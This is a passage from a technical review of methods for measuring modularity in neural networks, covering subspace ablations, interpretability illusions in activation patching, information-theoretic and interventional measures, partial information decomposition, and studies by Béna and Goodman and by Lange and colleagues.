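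Two other pairs of tasks did not separate. Both pairs included a task in which the network compared two stimuli. The second task was the same comparison after a delay in one pair, and a version in which the network had to ignore some of the stimuli in the other. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for linear maps was at most 0.05 in the softplus networks and almost zero in the tanh networks, as expected if the tasks share their core computation. This also limits the finding, because the researchers recovered a separation between two unrelated tasks, not a division of the whole network into modules.

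### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues had no task answers to train the readouts on for existing vision and language models, so they used pairs of inputs. In the vision experiments, some pairs showed the same scene in two artistic styles, and others showed two scenes in the same style. They trained Q so that images with the same content lay close together in the content block and images with the same style lay close together in the style block. For language, they paired sentences with the same meaning or the same grammatical structure.

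They write in the abstract that these functions dissociate under subspace ablation, but the tests they describe for these models measure retrieval. For each test image, they found the 99 nearest images in each block and counted how many had the same style or the same content. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, same-style images were 16.1 times as common among the nearest images in the style block as in the content block when a linear map was used. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with groups of neurons. For content, the ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Most other vision models showed the same order, but in the ResNets even the linear map gave ratios only slightly above 1.

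The language results were similar. For each sentence, the researchers mixed one match with 70 distractors and checked whether the match was the nearest sentence in each block. They scored a block's advantage as 0 if the match was nearest just as often in the other block, and 1 if it was never nearest there. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the syntax block's advantage was 0.33 when the blocks were groups of neurons and 0.94 after a linear map. The meaning block's advantage rose from 0.16 to 0.66. The researchers note that paraphrases often share words, which makes them easier to match by meaning.

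Retrieval shows that information about style or grammar is available in a subspace, but not that the model uses it there. In the motion and colour experiment, single directions explained 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion evidence and 76% for the colour evidence, yet removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing the subspaces found in the vision and language experiments could also have little effect, so those experiments are much weaker evidence of functional modularity than the ablations in recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues propose a behavioural test as the next step, such as removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can still judge texture but no longer recognizes objects.

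### Could the map create the separation?

Q is flexible, and the researchers train it with labels for the functions they hope to separate, so it might impose a division on the network instead of finding one. This worry is justified if there is no limit on the map. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will then align any network with any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights could not do a task, but non-linear maps made them appear, with a perfect score, to implement an algorithm for it.

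Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, and all three levels here are linear. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others think the restriction may be unnecessary. The limit on the condition number was fairly loose in practice, since some of the vision maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another.

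As controls, Saha and colleagues tested 100 random maps for each of ten networks trained on motion and colour. These maps stretched space by the same amounts as the learned map but in random directions. The team also retrained the learned maps after shuffling the correct answers. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random ones and 0.010 for those trained on shuffled answers. Shuffling the style and content labels in a vision model likewise reduced retrieval to about chance. The method also did not separate the content of a digit image from the digit's identity, a separation that should be impossible because the content determines the identity.

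A flexible map alone therefore does not produce a double dissociation. The ablations on new trials also show that the map is not just fitted to particular examples, and that the network's own later computations fail when a block is missing. But a map could still rely on a property of the network that is present on every trial and not normally used.

### Directions that a network does not normally use

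Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The output equals the input, and h3 carries that value. Neuron h1 varies with x but has no effect on the output, while h2 could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose x is 1 and we copy in part of the activity from a run where x was 5, a procedure called patching. Copying h3 changes the output to 5, while copying h1 or h2 alone leaves it at 1. But if we copy only the component along the diagonal between h1 and h2, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference in h1 between the two runs now changes h2 as well, so the diagonal appears to carry the input even though it plays no part in the normal computation.

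Ablation has the same weakness. If x is 5 and we remove the component along that diagonal, the activations change from (5, 0, 5) to (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output is 0. The output is also 0 for every other input, so testing on new inputs would not reveal the problem. Setting both h1 and h2 to zero would reveal it, because the output stays at 5.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for units or directions that become active only under an intervention. It describes one safeguard, which is to restrict altered activations to weighted averages of those that occur naturally for the intended class of input. In the example, this would rule out any nonzero value of h2.

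Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a sentence with the name that had appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that patching it changes the answer in a chosen way. Here the patch was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name. A score of 100% means that, on average, it cancelled the preference for the right name, and higher scores mean that it reversed it:

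| Patched activity | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Part of the direction that is read later | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Remaining part of the direction | 0% | 13.9% |

For the residual stream, "read later" means read by three attention heads known to copy the right name. In the MLP layer, patching the whole layer had almost no effect, but patching one learned direction had a large effect. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that later layers cannot read was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

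Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test would also reject h3 in the three-neuron network. The direction of h3 is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5 because the part is shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as in an ordinary patch, restores the output to 5. But the misleading diagonal then passes the test too, because with a single output, the parts of both directions that affect it point the same way. Neither form of the test can therefore distinguish h3 from the diagonal in this network.

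Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in their small example, since a rotation of the hidden layer would make the diagonal the faithful direction. In a real model, they argue, such a rotation would have to mix activity from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of the answers. The reply is that several components normally contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is still important.

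A simpler check is to compare the effect of patching part of a state with the effect of patching all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole state. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must change the output in the opposite direction. Suppose two inputs differ by (1, 0) in a two-dimensional state, and the output is the sum of the coordinates. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The first direction has a larger effect than the whole because patching along it also moves the state along the second coordinate, in which the inputs do not differ. Its larger effect therefore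 does not mean that it captures the difference more cleanly.

In language models, the directions that DAS found with its usual training objective had a larger effect than the whole state at most of the tested sites inside the network. Training DAS to match a target effect instead of rewarding larger ones removed most of the excess. By this standard, the effect of the GPT-2 direction in the residual stream is also somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%, even though the direction passed the earlier test.

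The maps that Saha and colleagues train are less exposed to this bias, because the objective rewards blocks for containing enough information, not for doing damage when ablated. But every 100 epochs (passes through the training data) they estimated how much selective damage each map would do, and they kept the best version. This favours maps with large effects, whatever the cause. They also report no test on networks with random weights. For recurrent networks, such a test would need a trained output layer, since an untrained network can't do the tasks and has no accuracy to lose. For the image models, the test would be simple and would show how much of the separation between content and style comes from the images.

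The controls make it unlikely that the tanh result is an accident of fitting. But they do not show whether the network normally keeps the two tasks in the subspaces that the map found, or whether removing those subspaces disrupts the network by creating activations that never otherwise occur.

### Finding a basis without choosing the tasks

The methods above require a researcher to name the functions in advance. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) instead proposes choosing new coordinates, called a basis, from the network's computations and then looking for modules. The basis should leave out directions that do not affect the output and make the remaining ones interact as little as possible from one layer to the next.

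The method finds it using the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in one layer changes when a number in the previous layer changes slightly. The singular vectors of this table are pairs of directions, one in each layer, such that a small step along the direction in the earlier layer changes the later layer only along its partner. Suppose the layer after the rotated one computed 2·y1 and y2. The singular vectors in the rotated layer would then be (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the two directions that separate the tracks, and we would have found them without specifying what the tracks compute. If the next layer instead weighted y1 and y2 equally, the singular vectors alone would not identify these directions, because any other perpendicular pair would do as well.

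After changing the basis in every layer, one can draw a graph whose nodes are the new directions and whose edges show how strongly they interact. In small networks trained on modular addition and on CIFAR-10 photographs, the method isolated the directions that mattered for the computation, and the graph helped the researchers interpret them. The method did not work well on two language models, GPT-2 small and one trained on simple stories. The interactions were sometimes sparser than with principal component analysis, a standard method that picks the directions of greatest variance, but they were still fairly dense, and the directions were no easier to interpret.

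These results show that a basis chosen to make interactions sparse can still leave a dense graph. Another basis, perhaps a nonlinear one, might still reveal modules in the language models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decompose the weights instead, which avoids choosing a basis for the activations.

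## Can modularity be measured by the information that parts exchange?

A module should pass more information among its own parts than it exchanges with the rest of the network, whether those parts are neurons or subspaces. Information theory measures information in bits, but its standard measure, mutual information, counts the bits that two parts share, and two parts can share a lot of information without exchanging any.

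### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible values, and p is the probability of each. Suppose we consider only whether a neuron is active. If it is active on half of all inputs, its entropy is 1 bit. If it is active on 9 of every 10 inputs, its entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.469 bits. It carries less information because we could usually guess its state, and a neuron that is always active carries none.

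Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

I(B;C) = H(B) + H(C) − H(B,C)

H(B,C) is the entropy of the pair. If B is active on 9 of 10 inputs and C is active on the same 9, H(B,C) and the mutual information are both 0.469 bits. If C is active equally often but independently of B, H(B,C) is 0.938 bits and the mutual information is 0.

Some measures apply these formulas to a graph instead of to activity. *Modularity and Mutual Information in Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) argues that graph modularity and mutual information in networks are essentially the same, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* defines a score between 0 and 1 for any weighted graph. In the two-track network, if we pick an edge at random and learn which track one end is in, we also know the track of the other end, which gives us 1 bit of information.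 This bit describes the wiring and would be the same whatever the network computed, so a functional measure has to count the bits in the activations instead.

### Shared information without exchange

Suppose each input of the two-track network is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then h1 and h2 are both 0 half the time, only h1 is 1 a quarter of the time, and only h2 is 1 a quarter of the time. This pair has an entropy of 1.5 bits, as does the pair h3 and h4. If the four inputs are independent, the mutual information between the tracks is 0, as it should be for separate modules.

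If x3 always equals x1 and x4 always equals x2, the second track has the same activations as the first, and the mutual information between the tracks rises to its maximum of 1.5 bits. But the weights have not changed, silencing h1 and h2 still leaves y2 correct, and the tracks exchange no information because no signal passes between them.

Real data often contain such correlations. *Selection Theorems*, a series of online posts on modularity by a team formed at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, gives the example of a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. If many of the shadows belong to ducks, the two counts will be correlated, so the two counting circuits would have high mutual information even if they were completely separate.

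In theory, modules also don't require independent inputs. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) works out when the best representation is modular for linear autoencoders, simple networks that encode data and then reconstruct it. Roughly, the joint range of the underlying variables must be close to rectangular. Two correlated variables can meet this condition if every combination of high and low values sometimes occurs. A measure that equates modularity with independence would penalize a network that represents such variables in separate modules.

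### Why conditioning on the input does not help

The conditional mutual information I(B;C|A) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about C when the input, A, is already known. This discounts what both parts get from the input, but in a standard network it also makes the measure 0 for every pair of parts, because every activation is a fixed function of the input and knowing A leaves no uncertainty about B or C. Zero is the right value for the two tracks, but not for h1 and y1, because h1 feeds directly into y1.

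Subtracting the information common to all three variables from I(B;C) fails for the same reason. That common information is I(B;C) − I(B;C|A), which here equals I(B;C), so the subtraction always leaves 0.

The team gives the example of a part B that divides the input by three and a part C that adds the result to the input. The input determines what B will send, but C does no division, so it still needs B's result. Mutual information does not measure the work of computing something that the input already determines.

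### An interventional measure

The team had been using a normalized version of Q, which it adopted, according to its *Introduction*, "for lack of a better one". In 2022 it set out what a better measure should do:

- It should score a network relative to a partition, and the natural partition is the one that scores highest.
- It should be highest when modules exchange nothing, and lowest when every pair of parts shares as much information as any other pair.
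- It should allow modules to contain smaller modules.
- It should depend on the flow of information and not on the architecture.

Q and the n-cut fail the last requirement. Suppose we add a neuron d = ReLU(−x1 − x3) to the two-track network and connect it to both outputs with weights of 1. Because the inputs are never negative, d is always 0 and doesn't affect the outputs. But if we count it as part of the first track, Q falls from 0.5 to 0.37 and the n-cut rises from 0 to 0.25. The team also objected that the n-cut ignores biases, which can determine whether a neuron ever becomes active.

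Its own proposal was to intervene on one part and watch the other:

1. Run the network on the training data and record how often each value of B occurs.
2. Run it again, but replace B's activations with values drawn from that record without regard to the current input.
3. Record how C responds to each inserted value, and calculate the mutual information from these responses.

The formula is:

I(B→C) = Σ P(b) P(c|do(b)) log₂ [P(c|do(b)) / P(c)]

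The sum runs over all values b and c, and do(b) means that the researcher sets B to b. Without the "do", the sum would be ordinary mutual information.

In the two-track network with copied inputs, replacing h1 and h2 has no effect on h3 and h4, so the tracks exchange 0 bits. The same replacement determines whether y1 is 0 or 1, so 1 bit passes from h1 and h2 to y1. The measure can therefore distinguish information that parts share from information that they exchange, which ordinary mutual information could not do.

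Resample ablation makes the same replacement and carries the same risk of unnatural states, but it measures the damage to the output instead of how many bits pass between parts.

To turn this into a modularity score, the team suggested splitting the network into two groups in every possible way and measuring the exchange across each split. The split with the least exchange would give the modules, and the score would be the average exchange divided by the least. For the two tracks, the least exchange is 0, so this formula gives no finite score for a perfectly modular network. The search also takes a lot of computation, since there are 524,287 ways to split even 20 neurons into two groups. The team proposed sampling the splits, searching them with a genetic algorithm, or using a score that is faster to compute, such as Q, for most of the search.

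The team offered no proof for the proposal and had tried it only on a thought experiment about coin tosses. They were unsure which distribution to draw the inserted values from, how to account for small groups that send little information in any case, and how many modules to look for. They also had no settled method for parts that span several layers, which can send information in both directions.

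When a reader asked how anyone could estimate the joint distribution of so many activations, the team replied that there was nothing to estimate, because the activations recorded over one pass through the training data are the distribution the network trains on. That deals with sampling error, but ordinary mutual information still has a practical problem. A large group of neurons rarely has exactly the same activations for two inputs, so its activations identify the input. The mutual information between any two such groups would be log₂ of the number of inputs, or about 15.9 bits for 60,000 images, whether or not they were modules, so a useful measure needs a coarser description of the activations.

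Another reader, uneasy about pushing a highly capable AI system into unfamiliar states, suggested measuring how well a second network could predict one group's activations from another's. This needs no intervention, but it would bring back the problem of correlated inputs, because h1 predicts h3 perfectly when x3 and x4 are copies.

By then the team was also considering subspaces instead of groups of neurons. Two members, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin, later worked on *The Local Interaction Basis*.

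### Counting bits in a trained network

Activations are usually continuous, so researchers who measure information by counting states first sort them into bins. The choice of bins can determine how much information they find. A value spread evenly between 0 and 1 shares 1 bit with an exact copy of itself when there are two equal bins, and 10 bits when there are 1,024. The number grows without limit as the bins get finer.

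Coarse bins do not solve the problem of high dimension. Twenty neurons with two bins each have 1,048,576 possible joint states, far more than the number of images in most small datasets. With ten bins each, they have 10²⁰.

*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) makes the calculation manageable by using the ten digit labels as the input variable instead of the pixels. The labels contain only 3.32 bits, so undersampling the hidden states causes smaller errors. Using labels also avoids the problem of conditioning on the input, because images with the same label can produce different activations.

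They measured relay information, the information about the label that passes through a group of neurons to the output, given the state of all the other neurons. Information that the other neurons also carry doesn't count. To find the group responsible for a digit, they started with the whole hidden layer and repeatedly dropped the neuron whose removal reduced this information the least. For 20 neurons, this took about 30 seconds, compared with about 24 hours for checking every possible group. Fewer than 0.9% of the possible groups carried more information than the groups found this way.

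Hintze and Adami tested the method on a network whose modules they knew. They trained ten networks with two hidden neurons each to recognize one digit, then joined them into a single network with 20 hidden neurons. Apart from some sampling noise, the method picked out the right pair of neurons for every digit. In an ordinary network of the same size, the groups for different digits overlapped heavily. Hintze and Adami conclude that the information in this network did not have a clear modular structure.

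Ablation partly confirmed the measurements. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage from silencing groups of neurons in the composite network, and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The weaker relationship fits the finding that many neurons in the ordinary network carried information but could be silenced individually without much effect.

Redundancy can also make the search's result arbitrary. Suppose three neurons carry the information about a digit and two others carry the same information. Removing any one of the five loses no information, so there is no basis for choosing which to remove first, but that choice determines which set the search identifies as the module. Exploring every alternative would avoid this but take much longer.

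Other methods avoid counting states. *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* (2020) groups neurons to minimize the mutual information between the groups. It estimates this from a matrix of similarities between samples, without requiring the underlying distribution. Lange and colleagues group units by the similarity of their activity or of their effects on the loss, rather than measuring information in bits.

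### Training groups to share less

Mutual information can also serve as a training penalty. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, split the neurons of a recurrent network into two equal groups before training. The loss combined the task error, an L2 penalty on the weights and an estimate of the mutual information between the groups.

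A second network, T, supplied the estimate. It received pairs of states, one from each group. Some were real pairs from the same moment, and others were shuffled pairs from different moments. The estimate is:

average of T over real pairs − log(average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs)

Training T raises this number towards the true mutual information. If the groups are independent, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution and the estimate stays near 0. The main network is trained to lower this estimate. If T is too weak, the groups may appear independent when they are not, so the researchers trained T 20 times for each update of the main network. They also added random noise to the states to stabilize training. The noise also keeps the mutual information between two exact copies finite.

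In one task, the network received the sum of two chaotic signals and had to separate them. With the penalty, Q calculated from the correlations between neurons was 0.375, where the maximum for two groups is 0.5. A search for communities in the correlations recovered the original groups almost perfectly without being given them. But the training rewarded something close to this result, since groups with little mutual information are also weakly correlated.

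Output separation is more independent evidence. It is 0 if both groups connect equally strongly to both outputs and 1 if each group connects to only one output. It averaged 0.173 with the penalty and 0.021 without it, so the groups divided the outputs, though far from completely. The weights had a Q of only 0.088, compared with −0.005 without the penalty. Without L2, the Q for correlations was still 0.380, but the Q for weights fell to 0.013 and output separation to 0.041.

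In the other task, the network had to remember two bits that changed independently. All 20 runs succeeded with and without the penalty, and the penalty raised the average Q for correlations from −0.016 to 0.299. In ten of the runs, however, the weights were not clearly modular. In the example that Tomoda and colleagues examine, one group handled both bits while the other was almost disconnected and mostly produced noise. The two groups therefore shared little information, which reduced the penalty even though the network had not divided the work between them.

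Both tasks had independent sub-tasks, which suits the method. If we trained the two-track network the same way on copied inputs, the correct modular solution would receive the largest possible penalty. The network could avoid the penalty entirely by computing both outputs in one group and keeping the other inactive.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Even the interventional measure can miss an exchange when a signal matters only in combination with another. Suppose D is 1 half the time, and C is 1 if exactly one of B and D is 1 (the XOR function). B and D together determine C, and switching B while D stays fixed always switches C. But C is 1 half the time whichever value we insert for B, so the measured information from B to C is 0 bits.

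Partial information decomposition (PID) has a separate term for this case. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts: redundant information (R), which either source provides alone; unique information (U₁ and U₂), which only one of them provides; and synergistic information (S), which is available only from both together. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, write it as:

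I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁
I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂
I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

If two sources are identical and the target copies them, the information is redundant. If the sources are independent and the target copies only the first, the information is unique to that source. In the XOR example, all the information is synergistic.

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information, but the three equations contain four unknowns. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that subtracting one mutual information from another cannot determine the unknowns, so researchers must choose a definition for one of them. A common choice sets R to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes this choice as standard for normally distributed variables but possibly unsuitable for others. Some properties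 that researchers want from a definition are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose.

The choice matters even for the two-track network. When its inputs are independent, as before, and the target is both outputs together, each track provides 1 bit about the target and the two tracks together provide 2 bits. The common definition sets R to 1, which makes S equal to 1 and leaves the two separate tracks with no unique information (U₁ and U₂ are both 0). If R were 0, which seems more natural since the tracks have nothing in common, each track would have 1 bit of unique information and there would be no synergy.

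*Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) avoids the redundancy term by analysing the complete function, so the inputs cannot share information with each other. In the two-track network, this would remove the correlation between x1 and x3 even if they were always equal in the data. If the data do not specify the whole function, the method samples complete functions consistent with the data. The result then depends partly on inputs that the network may never receive.

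Proca and colleagues connect PID with modularity. A network that learns two tasks could use separate neurons for each, which would produce unique and perhaps redundant information. Or it could use the same neurons for both and distinguish the tasks by their joint activity, which would be synergistic. In their experiments, synergy increased as small networks learned several different tasks. That fits the second strategy, but there can also be synergy within a group of neurons devoted to a single task, and an average over all pairs of neurons doesn't show which pairs belong to the same group.

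They also trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons to compute XOR or to copy one of two inputs. Dropout increased redundancy for both tasks. After training, removing the most synergistic neurons first did more harm than removing the least synergistic ones first, especially for XOR. The copying networks trained with dropout worked until they had lost more than half their neurons.

The number of terms in a PID grows so fast with the number of sources that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more. Researchers therefore calculate only some of the terms or work with small subsets of sources. Riedl and Rosas describe a study of language models by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who decomposed the information in every pair of attention heads and ranked each head by its balance of synergy and redundancy. Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early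 and late ones. Networks with random weights did not show this pattern. Ablating synergistic heads reduced performance on complex tasks more than ablating redundant heads did.

The study recorded only the size of each head's output for each token, so it discarded any information in the output's direction. It also could not detect synergy that appears only among three or more heads. Ranking the heads from redundant to synergistic does not divide them into groups, since two heads with the same rank may take part in different computations.

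## Why do the measures disagree about the same network?

Different measures of modularity often give conflicting results for the same network. The wiring can be almost perfectly modular even when both halves of the network are involved in everything the network does, and two functional measures can sort the same neurons into different groups.

### Modular wiring with mixed function

Béna and Goodman compared structure with function in the two-digit networks described earlier, in which each half of 100 neurons sees one digit and needs only one bit from the other half. They set the wiring by choosing p, the fraction of the possible links between the halves that exist. Q then follows from p:

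Q = ½ (1 − p) / (1 + p)

With n neurons in each half, there are 2n² links inside the halves and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Chance would put half of the links there, and subtracting 1/2 gives the formula. For halves of 100 neurons, it gives these values:

| p | Links in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.4999 |

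The 2021 version of the study used three measures of specialization. For the first, the researchers froze the trained network and retrained only its narrow output stage to name one digit from the activity of one half. For the second, they learned a weight mask for each digit and checked which half contained the surviving weights. For the third, they compared a half's activity on pairs of inputs that shared one digit. The activity should be similar if the half specializes in that digit.

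All three measures of specialization increased as links became sparser, but the retraining and correlation measures rose only once Q was above about 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. The mask measure began to rise at a lower Q, but rose substantially only once Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.45 could therefore look very modular by its wiring, somewhat specialized by the mask measure and hardly specialized by the other two.

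Much of the disagreement between Q and the functional measures comes from Q's scale. Q depends on the share of links that cross between the halves, while specialization depends on how much information those links can carry. A hundred links can carry far more than one bit, yet going from 100 crossing links to none covers only the last 2% of the scale. Q is also calculated here from the number of links and not their trained strengths, so it would stay the same if training made most of the crossing links useless.

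### The 2025 version

The version in *Nature Communications* (January 2025) has different networks, measures and conclusions from the 2021 version. Both share one preprint entry, and some stored copies contain only the 2021 text, so a figure attributed to the paper may come from either version.

In the new version, Béna and Goodman used recurrent modules of 25 neurons, which ran for two to five time steps. They replaced the mask measure with ablation and used separate probes, small networks trained to read a digit from one module's activity. Each measure gives a number M(m,k) for the link between module m and digit k. They convert it into a specialization score in three steps:

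M̄(m,k) = (M(m,k) − b) / (1 − b)
Fₘ = M̄(m,0) − M̄(m,1)
F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

Here b is the value expected if the module and the digit are unrelated, such as 10% accuracy for random guessing. Suppose a probe reads digit 0 from module 0 with 91% accuracy and digit 1 with 55%. After the first step these become 0.9 and 0.5, so F₀ is 0.4. If the two accuracies are swapped for module 1, F₁ is −0.4 and the network's score F is 0.4.

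All three measures were low even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. With 25 neurons per module, a network with a Q of 0.4 still has about 70 links in each direction between the modules.

The title of the 2021 version was that extreme sparsity gives rise to specialization. The later version treats sparse links as one condition among several:

- **Data:** specialization was weak if the two digits were often the same, and stronger if the modules received letters from two separate sets.
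- **Resources:** smaller modules and fewer links between them both increased specialization. With separate inputs, the number of links mattered most. With shared inputs, module size mattered most, because modules specialized when one alone was too small to recognize both digits.
- **Outputs:** modules specialized more if they fed a common output layer than if each had its own output and the more confident one gave the answer.

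Part of the data's effect may come from the measure itself. If the two digits in each pair always matched, a probe that could read one from a module could also read the other. Even two modules with no links between them would have an F of 0 when tested on such pairs.

When the modules had separate outputs, one often made most of the decisions and therefore needed information about both digits, while the other supplied context. If the deciding module represented both digits equally well and the other represented only its own, F would be at most 0.5. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this division of labour is arguably a form of specialization, but their measures capture only specialization by digit.

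They also measured specialization at every time step. In densely linked modules, specialization fell as soon as the modules exchanged signals. It then stayed level with steady inputs but kept falling with noisy ones, probably because the modules could gain from further exchange. When the digits appeared at random times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialize in the other one. A single score for a recurrent network therefore depends on when researchers measure it.

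Building a network from modules gives it separate parts, but does not guarantee that each part will specialize in a useful piece of the task. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* studies this problem theoretically in linear networks.

### Neurons with similar causes or similar effects

Béna and Goodman knew in advance which groups to test. Lange and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons with similar functions, which requires a definition of "similar". Two neurons are similar upstream if inputs affect them alike, and downstream if they affect the outputs or the loss alike. The study used two basic measures of each kind. For neurons i and j, they are:

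- Covariance (upstream): |Σₖ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)
- Input sensitivity (upstream): |Σₖ Σₐ (∂hᵢ/∂xₐ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₐ)| / K
- Output sensitivity (downstream): |Σₖ Σ_b (∂y_b/∂hᵢ)(∂y_b/∂hⱼ)| / K
- Loss Hessian (downstream): |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, h̄ᵢ is its average, and L is the loss. The index k runs over the K inputs in the dataset, a over the pixels of an image, and b over the outputs. Covariance is high if two neurons' activations rise and fall together, or in opposite directions. Input sensitivity is high if the same small changes to an image affect both neurons, and output sensitivity is high if both neurons affect the same outputs. The Hessian is the test based on Lipson's definition.

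Lange and colleagues also normalized each measure by dividing the value for neurons i and j by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), where Sᵢᵢ is neuron i's similarity to itself. This stops a few highly variable neurons from dominating the result. With the normalized versions, there are eight measures in all.

In the two-track network with independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, three of the four basic measures recover the tracks. The covariance is 0.028, the output sensitivity is 1 and the Hessian is 2 for h1 and h2, while all three are 0 for h1 and h3. But input sensitivity is 0 for every pair, even h1 and h2, which depend on the same inputs. These two units never respond at the same time, so one of the two derivatives is always zero.

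Now suppose we leave the hidden neurons as they are but connect them to two different outputs:

u = h1 + h3
v = h2 + h4

Covariance still groups h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, since nothing before the outputs has changed. Both downstream measures now group h1 with h3 and h2 with h4. Neither grouping is wrong, because the first pairs neurons that share inputs and the second pairs neurons that share outputs.

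If we apply Q to either table of similarities, we get 0.5, the highest possible value for two groups. But if we apply it to one table using the partition from the other, we get −0.5. Two measures can therefore give a layer the same modularity score while grouping its neurons into different modules.

### What the trained networks showed

Lange and colleagues looked for this kind of disagreement in more than 300 fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, two of 256, or five of 64, and the researchers varied the strength of L1, L2 and dropout regularization. For each layer, they computed all eight tables of similarities, searched each table for the partition with the highest Q, and compared the partitions. Each comparison gives a score between 0 and 1, which is low if the two partitions are unrelated and high if one predicts the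 other well.

The partitions from different upstream measures generally agreed well, as did those from different downstream measures. Upstream partitions agreed little with downstream ones, in the wide and deep networks as well as the basic ones. Lange and colleagues call the difference "striking", but they present the values as colour maps and give no averages in the text.

Other choices mattered less. Normalization usually made little difference. Covariance differed moderately from input sensitivity, as did the Hessian from output sensitivity. Training with a strong L1 penalty produced some agreement between upstream and downstream measures, but only when the downstream measures were not normalized.

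The low agreement could have arisen by chance, because a table of similarities may have many different partitions with almost the same Q, and two searches could return different ones. To check, the researchers scored each partition on the other measure's table, as in the example with u and v. The results broadly confirmed the split between upstream and downstream.

Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training, but much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks. The downstream agreement comes partly from the formulas themselves. In a ReLU network, a small change in a hidden neuron changes the outputs proportionally, so the Hessian contains the same derivatives as output sensitivity and differs only in how it weights and combines the outputs. In the two-track network, the Hessian is exactly twice the output sensitivity. Agreement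 between these two measures is therefore weak evidence that training has produced modules. Training also slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream measures, but did not eliminate their disagreement.

These results come from one simple dataset, and Lange and colleagues note that it may not have a meaningful modular solution. If there are no natural sub-tasks, different measures might pick up different incidental patterns.

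### Dropout

Before the experiments, Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons, that an L2 penalty would hardly affect Q, that an L1 penalty would raise it, and that all the measures would behave alike. All four predictions were wrong to some degree. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, L2 raised it too, and L1 had a surprisingly weak effect.

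Q can rise because a layer splits into more groups or because the existing groups become more distinct. Dropout barely changed the number of groups, so Lange and colleagues concluded that it made the neurons within each group more alike. They suggest that having nearly identical neurons helps a network keep working when dropout removes some at random during training.

Copying neurons can raise Q without changing what a network computes. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are unrelated, so there are no similar neurons to group. If we replace each neuron with two exact copies and halve the outgoing weights, every output stays the same, but the layer now has two groups of perfectly correlated neurons and Q is 0.5. Lange and colleagues say that such an increase has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module, and that it may also explain why the networks that Filan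 and colleagues trained with dropout were more clusterable.

The size of dropout's effect on Q depended on the measure and the layer. In the five-layer networks, dropout raised Q most in the early layers for upstream measures and in the later layers for downstream ones. In the wide networks, dropout had a much smaller effect relative to the other methods, and L1 appeared to raise Q on downstream measures, as predicted. But a slightly stronger L1 penalty made the networks less accurate.

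### Indirect paths

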